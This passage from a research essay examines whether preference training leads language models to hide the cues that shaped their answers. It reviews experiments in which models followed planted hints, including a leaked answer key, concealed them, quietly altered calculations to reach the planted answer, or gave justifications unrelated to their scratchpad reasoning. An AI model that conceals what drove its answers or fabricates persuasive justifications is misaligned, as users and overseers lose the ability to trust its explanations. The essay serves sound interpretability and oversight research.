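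If two replies have equal scores, P is 50%. Solved for the difference in scores, the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the graders' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The language model then learns to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it began. If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over replies and π is the distribution after training, the aim is to choose π so as to maximise

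> (average of r(x, y) when replies come from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of drifting, so a small β means strong optimisation. The best distribution is

> π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the optimum, substitute it into the aim, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*. In words, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. When comparing two replies, Z(x) cancels out, so training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

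Suppose a model has followed a cue and can give its answer in a reply that discloses the cue or in one that conceals it. Graders prefer the concealing reply 70% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. These figures are invented, and experiments are needed to find out whether real reward models prefer concealment. The table shows how often the model discloses the cue after training.

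| β | If it disclosed the cue 50% of the time before training | If it disclosed the cue 90% of the time before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

If the model starts out equally likely to disclose the cue or not, training with β = 1 makes it disclose the cue exactly as often as graders prefer disclosure. A lower β means stronger optimisation, which exaggerates the graders' preference. Graders chose the disclosing reply in three comparisons out of ten, but at β = 0.1 the model gives it about once in 5,000 replies.

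The effect of training also depends on how often the model showed the behaviour beforehand. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result, although its β is inverted, so a large value means strong optimisation. If a model shows a behaviour with probability p before training, training changes that probability in proportion to p(1 − p). A model that always or never disclosed cues would therefore not change, because its replies would not differ in disclosure and the reward could not select between them on that basis.

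The example is much simpler than real training. It has one prompt and two replies, while a real model can give countless replies, and training it on one prompt affects its replies to others. The example also assumes that graders' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model learns them perfectly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models make errors and developers may stop training early. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

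When some concealing replies earn more than others, mild and strong training can have opposite effects. Suppose every disclosing reply scores 0, while 99% of concealing replies score −1 and the remaining 1%, which are exceptionally convincing, score 3. Concealment earns less on average than disclosure. From an even start, training at β = 1 raises disclosure to 64%, but stronger training at β = 0.3 reduces it to less than 0.5%, because it favours the few convincing replies much more heavily. Shapira and colleagues note that a small number of very high-scoring replies can similarly reverse the direction of change in sycophancy. So even if mild training seems to make a model more honest, stronger training may make it less honest.

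Evidence on length suggests that optimisation can be very strong in practice. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work found that preference training greatly amplifies a slight skew towards long replies in the preference data. *AutoRule* (2025) cites a finding that reinforcement learning with length as the only reward could do about as well as training with a learned reward model. If that is right, much of the reward model's contribution was a crude preference for length that the language model could easily satisfy.

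The same arithmetic applies to the weak preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, graders in Anthropic's data chose it about 59% of the time. In the idealised model, at β = 0.1, that preference is enough to raise the share of agreeable replies from 50% to 97%. But this calculation assumes that the preference is the same on every prompt, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it varies.

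Optimisation can also favour the truth. Shapira and colleagues compared replies that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs with replies that corrected them, and found that reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward models favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Choosing among replies with Claude 2's preference model reduced two forms of sycophancy, while some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The last premise therefore supports only the claim that strong training amplifies whatever the reward favours on a given kind of prompt, which will sometimes be the honest reply.

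### Where the argument weakens

Preference training is less likely to remove reasoning that the model needs to reach the answer. Suppose the reward formula gives 3 points for a right answer, and leaving out the working reduces the chance of a right answer from 90% to 50%. Leaving it out then loses 1.2 points on average. If the tidier style gains 0.85 points, as in the example above, the reply with the working still earns more reward on average.

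This depends on the grader being able to recognise a right answer. If she can't, a right answer may score little higher than a convincing wrong one, and the protection disappears. The protection is strongest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and weakest for advice or contested questions. A disclosure could also be protected if writing it down helped the model. Chua and Evans suggest that mentioning a professor's opinion might help a model weigh it as evidence. Training would then favour keeping the mention, but they didn't test this.

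Persuasion also has less room to work when a grader can check each step. The survey by Pan and colleagues covers step-level rewards, which score each step as it ends, based on the prompt and everything written so far. With these, the reply could lose points for the false claim about Saturn's density at the step where it appeared, however well the rest read.

Checking each written step may be enough for a mathematical proof, but it isn't enough for advice. Every sentence of the chatbot's justification for the coach and minibus would pass, and the scores wouldn't reflect the considerations that the justification left out. Step-level grading would also have to judge whether the justification is complete, which brings back the difficulty of knowing what influenced the model.

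The pressure also goes away if no reward depends on how the reasoning reads. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward for correctness alone has no built-in bias towards overstating or understating confidence. But such a reward doesn't encourage good reasoning. *FaithRL* (2026) argues that it reinforces correct answers reached through bad reasoning, and proposes rewarding the faithfulness of individual steps.

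Finally, graders might prefer disclosure. If they chose the disclosing reply 70% of the time, then by the same formulas, training would raise disclosure from 50% to 99.98% at β = 0.1. That would be an improvement, but the reward still wouldn't depend on z. The model could learn to credit the astronomer even when his opinion hadn't affected its answer, because graders liked to see him mentioned.

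## Experiments on preference training and disclosure

If graders prefer replies that conceal a cue, preference training should lower the disclosure rate. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing different models, training a model against a reward model, and testing saved copies of one model from successive stages of training. Many of the results fit the prediction, but none of the comparisons varies only the grading of the reasoning.

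### Reasoning models and ordinary chat models

Chua and Evans ran the cue test on DeepSeek-R1 and on DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built from the same base model. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and both models had to reason before answering. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured another option, the models switched to it at similar rates, 18.7% for R1 and 15.3% for V3. But the reasoning disclosed the professor's influence in 59% of R1's switched answers and only 7% of V3's.

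The table gives the disclosure rates for all seven cues they tried.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 7% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 0% |
| The same question shown earlier in the prompt with a wrong answer | 25% | 0% |
| A black square beside one option, after examples in which it marks the right answer | 25% | 1% |
| A white square used in the same way | 22% | 2% |
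| An answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had given it | 6% | 0% |
| A user who doubts the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" | 0% | 0% |

Models from Google and from the Chinese developer Qwen showed the same pattern. With the professor cue, the disclosure rates were 68% for Google's reasoning model and 13% for its ordinary model, and 47% and 5% for Qwen's. These pairs are less closely matched, because the Qwen models differ in size and Google has not said whether its two models share a base model.

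The highest rate for any model on "Are you sure?" was 2%. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others. An expert's opinion is a respectable reason to change one's mind, unlike a user's doubt. That would fit an explanation based on graders' tastes, but R1 also scored zero, and most of its training did not depend on how its reasoning read.

A model could also get a high disclosure rate by crediting every influence it can find, so Chua and Evans checked how often the professor had really changed the answer when a model credited him. He had 63% of the time for R1 but only 24% for Google's reasoning model, which in about three cases out of four credited him with an answer it also gave without him. On a score that combines this measure with the disclosure rate, R1 got 61 out of 100 and V3 got 12. Crediting the professor at random, as often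 as R1 did, would have scored 23, so R1's advantage doesn't come only from mentioning him more.

The comparison can't show what caused R1's advantage, because the two models differ in where the reasoning appears, whether it was graded, how long it is and how the model was trained. V3's reasoning was in its reply and presumably graded, while R1's was in a scratchpad and mostly ungraded. R1's reasoning was also about twice as long, with a median of 3,394 characters on the professor questions compared with 1,619 for V3, which left more room to mention a professor.

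Chua and Evans told the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, but disclosure did not rise significantly, so the low rates weren't just due to a lack of instructions.

They also tested a version of Meta's Llama-70B that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning for reasoning. It disclosed the professor's influence 48% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the original chat model. A model can therefore learn to disclose from examples alone. But the imitation was incomplete, since it disclosed the black-square cue only 9% of the time.

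### A chat model in the grader's place

Chua and Evans then tested whether a grader would give higher scores to responses that concealed a cue. They took questions on which a cue had changed a reasoning model's answer, and had the model answer each one ten more times. From these attempts they picked responses that disclosed the cue and others that concealed it, all giving the same answer, so an answer checker would have rewarded them equally. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o then scored each response separately from 0 to 10, with instructions to give higher scores to responses that followed the user's instructions.

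Excluding ties, the concealing response won 63% to 71% of the time, with the lowest rate for Google's reasoning model and the highest for Qwen's. By the formulas in the previous section, even a 63% preference would reduce disclosure from 50% to about 0.5% under strong training (β = 0.1).

Chua and Evans had no access to developers' reward models, which may not share this preference, so they used GPT-4o with a single generic instruction instead. The samples were also small. One of the win rates for individual cues has a margin of error of 39 percentage points, and for R1 they found no usable pairs with the black square. The results by cue range from 65% to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 63% unless that figure includes cues that the breakdown leaves out.

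Some prompts also told the model not to let the planted argument or example bias it. A response that disclosed the cue's influence admitted breaking that instruction, so a grader that rewards obedience should score it lower. This can't explain the whole result, because the concealing response also won with the professor and black square cues, whose prompts had no such instruction.

Length might explain GPT-4o's preference for concealing responses, though. When Chua and Evans picked the shorter response instead of using GPT-4o, the concealing one won 69% of the time for Google's model, 73% for R1 and 82% for Qwen's, about as often as it did with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have penalised the admission, the extra length or the backtracking that often came with it, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

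Finally, the responses that GPT-4o scored all came from reasoning models, whose writing is long and hesitant. A low score for such text suggests what preference training might do to it, but doesn't show that V3 once wrote this way and stopped because of training.

### A solution the model was told not to use

Ferreira and colleagues trained a model themselves so they could compare it before and after. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and gave it two tasks that each contained a forbidden cue.

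In the first, Math Book, the prompt contains an algebra problem and a short "math book" with three problems and two solutions. One of the solutions is for the algebra problem, but the prompt tells the model not to use the solutions. To find out whether the model used that solution anyway, the researchers replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem and compared the model's answers.

One problem asks how long a man needs to take five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. Without the solution in the prompt, the model multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution, it explained that he takes the first tablet at minute 0 and the last at minute 60, and correctly answered 60 minutes. The solution gives the same argument, but the model didn't mention having seen it.

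In the second task, BiasQA, the model chooses a pronoun for a sentence such as "The dental assistant explained to the patient that ___ would be starting the procedure soon." The prompt asks it not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. For comparison, the researchers replaced the occupation with the word "person". The model chose "she" for the dental assistant and "he" for the person.

Their main measure is an acknowledgment rate rather than a disclosure rate. It is the share of all responses that admit using the solution or a stereotype, whether or not the cue decided the answer. Another language model judged which responses contained an admission. Its labels matched the researchers' on 95% of a Math Book sample but only 79% of a BiasQA sample, where it often marked responses as admissions when they weren't.

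Before any training, Ferreira and colleagues had the model write 16 responses to each prompt and let a reward model pick the best one. On Math Book, when the prompt contained the solution, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgment fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. When the prompt did not contain the solution, selection raised accuracy even more, from 56.4% to 78.6%, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the reward model recognising right answers, rather than from it selecting responses that used the solution secretly. The fall in acknowledgment was also hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

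The BiasQA result is more convincing. Selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence named an occupation, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it used "person". The reward model favoured responses in which the occupation had influenced the pronoun. Acknowledgment also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%, but less than half as much as the share of stereotypical answers.

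Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). They had the model write ten responses to each prompt and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. They did this with two publicly available reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. After training, they counted unfaithful explanations. A response counted as unfaithful if its answer was right (on Math Book) or stereotypical (on BiasQA) only when the cue was present, and it did not disclose that the model had used the cue.

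With greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely next token, unfaithful explanations on BiasQA rose from 13.7% to 20.8% after training with the larger reward model. They barely changed with the smaller one, at 13.2%. On Math Book, the increases with greedy decoding were small. But when the researchers sampled 16 responses and took the majority answer, the share rose from 27% to 34% with both reward models. For a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the same measure rose from 21% to 40%.

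After training with the larger reward model, the model relied more on stereotypes in BiasQA but acknowledged using them about as often as before. The occupation's effect on its answers grew from 4.8 points to 17.6, while the acknowledgment rate was 26.3% before training and 25.8% after. On Math Book, acknowledgment rose slightly, from 1.6% to about 4%.

Acknowledgment on BiasQA fell clearly only with the smaller reward model, from 26.3% to 15.1%. It fell by a similar amount, from 14.3% to 3.9%, when the sentence contained "person" rather than an occupation that could be stereotyped, so training may just have made the model talk less about gender. The study is therefore better evidence that preference training can increase hidden reliance on a cue than that it teaches a model to stop disclosing cues.

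How far the result generalises depends on why the reward models gave admissions lower scores. Ferreira and colleagues had a larger Llama model write correct answers to 200 Math Book problems, with and without an admission that it had used the book. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the larger reward model gave lower scores to answers with the admission. When the prompt contained no such instruction, correct answers scored highly either way. The reward model therefore penalised evidence of a broken rule rather than disclosure in general. This finding may not apply to the astronomer's opinion about Saturn, which broke no rule. The effect is still serious, though, because overseers are often most interested in broken rules.

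The study also lacks a comparison with training that ignores the reasoning. In every trained version, the model reasoned in its reply and the reward model read all of it, so they all belong in the table's cell for graded reasoning in the reply. The missing comparison matters on Math Book because a program that checked only the answer would also have rewarded the model for copying the solution.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

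Ferreira and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by giving it the information it lacked. For each response, they reran the model that wrote it on the prompt without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response before the reward model scored it. The sentence was written as if by the model and admitted to using the solutions or stereotypes. Adding it usually lowered the response's score.

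The simple version added the confession whenever the answers with and without the cue differed. The targeted version added it only when the answer was right (on Math Book) or stereotypical (on BiasQA) with the cue but not without it. The targeted version is more precise, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations after training with each version.

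| | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller, simple repair | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Smaller, targeted repair | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger, simple repair | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
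| Larger, targeted repair | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

On BiasQA, the repair worked well, and all the repaired versions gave fewer unfaithful explanations than the untrained model. On Math Book, it helped much less. The simple repair made matters slightly worse with the larger reward model, and under majority voting every repaired version still gave more unfaithful explanations than the untrained model. One likely reason is noise, because the model gets only a little over half of the problems right without the solution, so its answer can easily change between runs for reasons unrelated to the cue.

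The repair also helped when the larger reward model only picked the best of 16 responses. The targeted version removed 41% of the solution's benefit on Math Book and 71% of the occupation's effect on BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the simple version. Adding the confession to every response, regardless of what had influenced the answer, did little. The repair therefore worked because of the information it carried rather than its wording.

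But the repair didn't make the model more candid on Math Book, where selected responses admitted using the solutions only about 2% of the time with or without it. That's because the researchers added the confession both to responses that had already admitted using the cue and to those that had concealed it, so an honest response gained nothing over a dishonest one. The repair discourages the model from using the cue, and it only works if the reward model already gives lower scores for using it. It wouldn't encourage a model to mention an astronomer whose opinion it was free to consider.

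### One model at successive stages

Most developers release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also released checkpoints of its OLMo-3 models from each stage of training. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot used four of these checkpoints to track a cue's effects through training: the pretrained model, trained to predict text; the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example responses; the model after DPO; and the final model, after outcome-based reinforcement learning.

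The cue was a block of metadata, placed with the question, that listed a wrong option as the answer. Dhoot chose 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, keeping only those that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without the cue. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash judged whether the reasoning concealed the cue's influence.

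The model followed the cue most often after supervised fine-tuning, and its reasoning concealed the cue in 43% of those cases. After DPO, it followed the cue slightly less often, but the concealment rate rose above 50%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then reduced cue-following to its lowest level but barely changed the concealment rate.

The reasoning also changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the model most often (49%) worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata disagreed, pointed this out and gave the planted answer instead. After DPO, such open self-doubt disappeared. In 42% of the cases, the model quietly changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a step so that the calculation led to the planted answer. In 63%, it reinterpreted the question, for example by redefining a variable, until that answer came out right, and some responses did both.

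This is the closest match so far to the change from exploratory working to persuasive justification. A derivation with an altered minus sign looks like working, but the model seems to have written the steps to fit the answer. A reader would also find this much harder to catch than a response in which the model admits to giving in.

The numbers are less certain than the description. The pretrained model followed the cue in about one response in ten and the fine-tuned model nearly twice as often, so fewer than about 400 of 2,000 responses followed the cue. These came from at most 100 questions, so many were repeated attempts at the same problem. A second test, on 60 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, found results in the same direction but with wider margins of error. Another language model, Claude, estimated how common each pattern was, although Dhoot writes that its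 estimates agreed with his own reading.

The concealment rate can also rise without any individual response becoming less honest. Suppose a model follows the cue on 20 questions, disclosing it on 11 and concealing it on 9, a concealment rate of 45%. If further training teaches the model to resist the cue on four of the 11 questions where it disclosed it, the model now conceals the cue on 9 of 16 questions, or 56%. Dhoot found only a slight fall in cue-following after DPO, so this effect probably explains part of the increase at most.

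The pretrained model had the highest concealment rate, but mostly because it wrote badly. In 85% of the concealing responses Dhoot examined, it ran on for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question. In another 9% it gave the answer before the reasoning, and in 6% it gave no reasoning. The large drop in concealment after supervised fine-tuning therefore shows mainly that the model had learned to answer questions properly.

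Dhoot also compared responses with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the unfaithful behaviour he measured by 0.08 to 0.13 at every stage except DPO. There, reasoning increased it by 0.02, which he takes as a sign that the model used its reasoning to justify the hint. But the increase was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that reasoning stopped helping after DPO.

OLMo-3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version for ordinary chat. Dhoot doesn't specify which he used. The reasoning was in a scratchpad if he used Think and in the reply if he used Instruct, so the study can't be assigned to a row of the table. The study's DPO stage belongs in the column for graded reasoning if the preference pairs included the reasoning text. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so moving from it to DPO changes the training method and the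 training examples as well as the grading.

### Newer evidence on the preference stage

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, used a different kind of test and found a larger change at the same stage. They asked models to summarise documents that made a claim the model would agree with, and otherwise identical documents that made the opposite claim. A faithful summary had to report the claim as written, but could add a separate disclaimer. They measured how much less often a model was faithful to the documents it disagreed with.

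For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, this gap grew from 5.0 points after supervised fine-tuning to 11.3 after DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, an earlier open model, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2. The failures also became harder to notice. On documents with unsafe or socially biased claims, the share of Tulu-3 summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that only hedged it rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

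This evidence concerns undisclosed changes to a source, not the reasons behind an answer, but the study includes experiments that the work on cues lacks. Zahraei and colleagues ran the Tulu-3 recipe on a pretrained Llama model. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a gap of 9.7 points, and DPO added 12.1, so preference training accounted for only a little over half of the total. When they rebuilt the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries of disagreeable documents and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

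Both runs used the same algorithm but different preferences, which is good evidence that the content of the preferences matters. It doesn't show that ordinary reward models favour distortion outright. When Zahraei and colleagues scored summaries with the Tulu-3 reward model, the faithful one scored higher in 79% of pairs about unsafe or biased claims and 97% of pairs about matters of opinion, though another way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result. They also caution that separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the preferences would require training matched models with several algorithms on identical data.

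Other work confirms that DPO doesn't have to make reasoning less faithful. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards responses relative to others in a group, to make reasoning more faithful. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, DPO improved faithfulness more consistently across sizes, while GRPO did better in the larger models.

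Concealment can also increase without preference training. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tested it with wrong hints of a kind not used in training. The responses that followed a hint mentioned it less often as training went on. This is evidence against the idea, which R1's results might suggest, that rewarding correct answers naturally produces disclosure. In OLMo-3, the same kind of training left concealment roughly unchanged, so the effect seems to vary with the model and the rest of its training.

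### The experiment that would isolate grading

The table shows why these comparisons can't settle whether grading the reasoning lowers disclosure.

| Comparison | Where the model reasons | Does a reward depend on the reasoning? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans: V3 and R1 | V3 in the reply, R1 in a scratchpad | Presumably yes for V3; for R1, only the harmlessness and language rewards | Length, training method and training data |
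| Ferreira and colleagues: before and after DPO | In the reply | Yes, in the added training | The amount of training and the pressure to give right answers |
| Dhoot: supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Not specified | Not in supervised fine-tuning; probably in DPO | Training method and training data |
| Zahraei and colleagues: ordinary and rebuilt pairs | The main test asks only for a summary | The preferences cover the summary | Only the preference pairs |

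A better experiment would start with four copies of one model, taken after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. Two copies would reason in the reply and two in a scratchpad. All four would train on the same prompts, with the same algorithm, reward model and number of steps. In each pair, the reward model would score one copy's reasoning and answer together, and only the answer from the other copy, after a program removed the reasoning. The ungraded reasoning might still change through feedback spillover, but the difference between the copies in each pair would show the added effect of grading the reasoning.

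If grading lowers disclosure, the copies with graded reasoning should disclose less, whether they reason in the reply or the scratchpad. If reasoning in the reply lowers disclosure, both copies that reason there should disclose less, whether or not the reward model reads their reasoning. Grading might also lower disclosure only in the reply, for instance if supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to write its replies for readers and its scratchpad for itself.

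The experiment needs a separate control for length, because choosing the shorter response was enough to favour concealment in Chua and Evans's data. Researchers could train another copy of the model with a reward for correct answers and short reasoning, without using a reward model. If that copy concealed cues as often as the graded copies, a preference for confident justification would not be needed to explain the result. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several reward models, because the two that Ferreira and colleagues used had different effects on BiasQA.

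The test should use cues the model has not met in training, including both permitted and forbidden influences. Besides the disclosure rate, the researchers should report how often each copy follows a cue, follows a cue and conceals it, and credits a cue that made no difference. Without these figures, a copy could appear more honest because it credits everything, or less honest because it has learned to resist the cues it used to disclose.

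The test would also need to be larger than Dhoot's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disclosure from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, each copy must give about 385 cue-driven answers to separate questions. If a cue changes 15% of answers, that takes about 2,600 questions. Testing on this scale takes little compute, but training takes much more, and each version should be trained several times because results vary between runs. Using small models would reduce the compute needed, and the public Tulu-3 recipe that Zahraei and colleagues used provides the training data and a starting point.

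## How the scratchpad and the reply differ in the same model

A researcher who can read both a reasoning model's scratchpad and its reply can check which of them mentions a cue. This comparison involves a single model with one training history, unlike the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It still doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because a scratchpad is usually much longer than a reply and serves a different purpose.

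### Where the cue turns up

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a cue test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA and six kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option. The cues were a professor's opinion, an earlier answer for the model to stay consistent with, a visual pattern, metadata, a grading key, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. The models chose the option that the cue pointed to in 10,506 of about 35,000 responses.

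Young then searched the scratchpad and the reply separately for words connected with the cue. For the professor cue, the words were "professor", "expert" and "authority". This is a weaker test than a disclosure rate, because the model can mention a professor without admitting that the cue decided its answer.

| Where the cue words appear | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
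| Scratchpad and reply | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Reply only | 48 | 0.5% |

The scratchpad-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Five of the 12 models were above 80%. One of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, followed a cue 819 times without using any cue words in its replies. DeepSeek-R1 was near the low end, at 23.7%.

R1's low figure is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument about graders' tastes. DeepSeek-AI trained R1's replies with a helpfulness reward, but R1 mentioned cues in its replies more readily than most of the other models. Young suspects that the cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward a model for keeping its scratchpad and reply consistent. This would explain why the two can differ, but not why the replies should become tidier, since a reward for the right letter doesn't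 depend on the explanation around it. Preference training on replies could make them tidier. Young's data can't settle the matter, because he didn't compare models trained with and without graded replies.

The kind of cue mattered too.

| Cue | Responses that followed it | Mentioned in the scratchpad only |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,239 | 62.7% |
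| A grading key | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

The professor comes last, which fits Chua and Evans's suggestion that models mention respectable influences more freely. But the average depends on which models followed him, and DeepSeek-R1 alone supplied 328 of the 2,037 cases. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think followed the professor 153 times and mentioned him only in its scratchpad in 149 of them, so it was no more likely to mention him in a reply than to mention a piece of metadata.

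### How much of the gap is plain brevity

Most of the 55.4% figure follows from how little the replies mention. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models filter cues out when they move from the scratchpad to the reply.

Cue words appeared in 87.8% of the scratchpads and 32.8% of the replies. Replies used a cue word after 37% of the scratchpads that had used one, and after 4% of those that hadn't. Because of this association, 5,820 responses had a cue word only in the scratchpad, fewer than the 6,194 expected if mentions in the two texts were independent.

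The totals largely determine this result. Cue words appeared in 9,222 scratchpads and 3,450 replies, so at least 5,772 scratchpads with a cue word must have preceded a reply without one, however the mentions were paired. The observed number is only 48 higher. Young puts more weight on how rarely a cue word appeared only in the reply. He found 48 such cases, where 422 would be expected if mentions in the scratchpad and the reply were independent. That pattern is real, but ordinary summarising would also produce it, because a summary rarely mentions something the longer text left out.

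Young read more than 60 responses closely and found that in the models with the widest gaps, the usual reply was a bare letter, which helps explain why the replies mention so little. He counts 447 such replies among GPT-OSS-120B's 452 responses to the grading key, though a table in the same paper counts 422 responses in all. A reply of just "C" can't mention a professor or anatomy. A fairer test would look only at replies that give some explanation and check whether they omit the cue more often than other considerations of similar importance.

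A word search can count a scratchpad as acknowledging a cue just because the scratchpad is long. A typical scratchpad in the study ran to more than 4,000 tokens, and several of the cue words, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", are ordinary words that could easily appear in that much text without referring to a cue. The search can also miss a reply that does acknowledge the cue. Qwen3.5-27B wrote in one reply that it had to choose D to satisfy "the automated grading system", but the passage Young quotes contains none of his words for that cue, which were "grader", "scoring" and "evaluation".

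Young's companion study of almost the same responses gives the best evidence that mentioning the professor is not the same as admitting to following the professor. A language model judged the reasoning as a whole and rated it faithful in 53.9% of the cases where a model had followed the professor, whereas the word search found the professor mentioned in about 97% of the scratchpads.

Some of the 10,506 answers may also have had nothing to do with the cue. Young's definition requires only that the answer match the cue's wrong option, so it would include a mistake the model would have made anyway. This could matter a good deal for the visual pattern, because only about 3% of the responses with that cue chose its option, and 38% of those used no cue word in either text.

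A smaller problem is that about 6.5% of the outputs hit a length limit, which could have cut off the reply. Young estimates that this changed the overall figure by at most three percentage points. But his breakdown doesn't quite match the overall figure of 55.4%, because he gives a scratchpad-only share of 65.6% for the outputs that hit the limit and 47.4% for the rest, which would average to about 49%.

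The gap still matters to someone who sees only the reply, because the cue is missing from it. But the study provides much stronger evidence that replies omit cues than that models single cues out for omission.

### When an omission misleads

A reply is supposed to be shorter than the reasoning behind it. If a model considers the professor's opinion, checks it against what it knows and finds a good independent reason for the same answer, a reply that gives only that reason is a fair summary. Leaving out a fact is misleading if it would change how much a reader should trust the answer. This was often the case in Young's sample, because every answer was wrong and the cue was frequently the reason for it.

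Young gave Step-3.5-Flash an anatomy question. In its scratchpad, the model wrote that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, and concluded that this would make A correct. It then wrote that the answer key had C, and chose C. Its whole reply was "C". The reply gives no false reason, and a letter is all a student might have asked for. It would still mislead her, because she would take C for the model's best judgement when the model had just concluded that A was correct.

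A reply with reasons can be much worse. On another question, about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's scratchpad argued for option B because high blood sugar encourages bacteria. The reply defended option D instead, on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. Young found nothing like this argument in the scratchpad, so the reply can't have been a summary of it. This is an unusually clear case of persuasive justification, and it came from one of the more open models in the study.

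Step-3.5-Flash handled the catheter question in a third way. It attributed its answer to "the provided answer key" but didn't mention that the prompt described unauthorised access to the key. A reader of that reply learns the most useful fact, that the model deferred to a key instead of reasoning its way to D, but not that the key was stolen. Young's word search looks for words such as "stolen" and "leaked", so it treats this reply much like the bare "C". It would treat an invented argument the same way if the argument contained none of those words. A single rate therefore combines omissions that differ greatly in how much harm they do.

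It also matters who supplied the cue. A user who typed the professor's opinion into the prompt knows it was there, even if she doesn't know it decided the answer. But if the cue was metadata in a file she uploaded, she may never have seen it. To measure how misleading an omission is, researchers could show readers the reply, ask how sure they are of the answer, then show them the omitted passage and ask again. If their confidence hardly changes, the omission was probably harmless.

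Young found a few signs of deliberate omission. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in one scratchpad that it would not explicitly call an option false in its final reasoning, "to avoid confusion". A passage like this is hard to explain by brevity alone, though an editor might make the same note for innocent reasons. Most of the omissions involve no such plan.

### Scratchpads leave things out too

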